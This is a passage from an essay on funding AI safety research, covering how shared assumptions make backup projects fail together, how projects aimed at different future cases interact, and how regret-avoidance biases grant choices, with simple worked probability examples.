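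Direct safety projects funded in case AI research tools come too late are a better backup when they rely on different assumptions. Suppose a grant officer funds two such projects, each with a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, both projects fail only 4% of the time. But if both assume that models reveal their plans in their written reasoning, and that assumption is the only thing that could go wrong, both fail 20% of the time. The officer would do better to replace one with a project that doesn't rely on written reasoning, even if the new project had a 40% chance of failing. If its failure were independent of the other's, both would fail only 8% of the time.

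A shared assumption matters less when the projects that rely on it are meant for different cases. In the portfolio, groundwork decides the outcome when alignment is hard and the tools come in time, and direct research decides it when alignment is easy and the tools don't. Only one of these cases can happen, so whether the two kinds of work would fail together doesn't change the overall chance of success. The officer should therefore look hardest for shared assumptions among projects meant for the same case. Savings and unfinished theories, for example, both help only if the tools come in time, and both may depend on a company's willingness to sell access to its best model.

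Finally, people may hedge to avoid feeling foolish. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret, rather than to do the most good, among the common mistakes in thinking about timelines. Suppose a small project is sure to produce 1 unit of value, while a slow one has an even chance of producing 10 or nothing. The slow project is worth 5 units on average. Compared with choosing the small project, the funder who chooses the slow one ends up 1 unit worse off if it fails and 9 units better off if it succeeds.

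Even a funder who wanted only to avoid the largest possible mistake should choose the slow project here, because missing out on 9 units is worse than losing 1. People tend to feel otherwise because they notice a project that was abandoned more than one that was never funded. The officer can correct for this by recording, with each grant, the probability that AI will overtake the work. If that probability was 50%, the officer should expect AI to overtake about half of such grants, and would have reason to reconsider only if it overtook far more.
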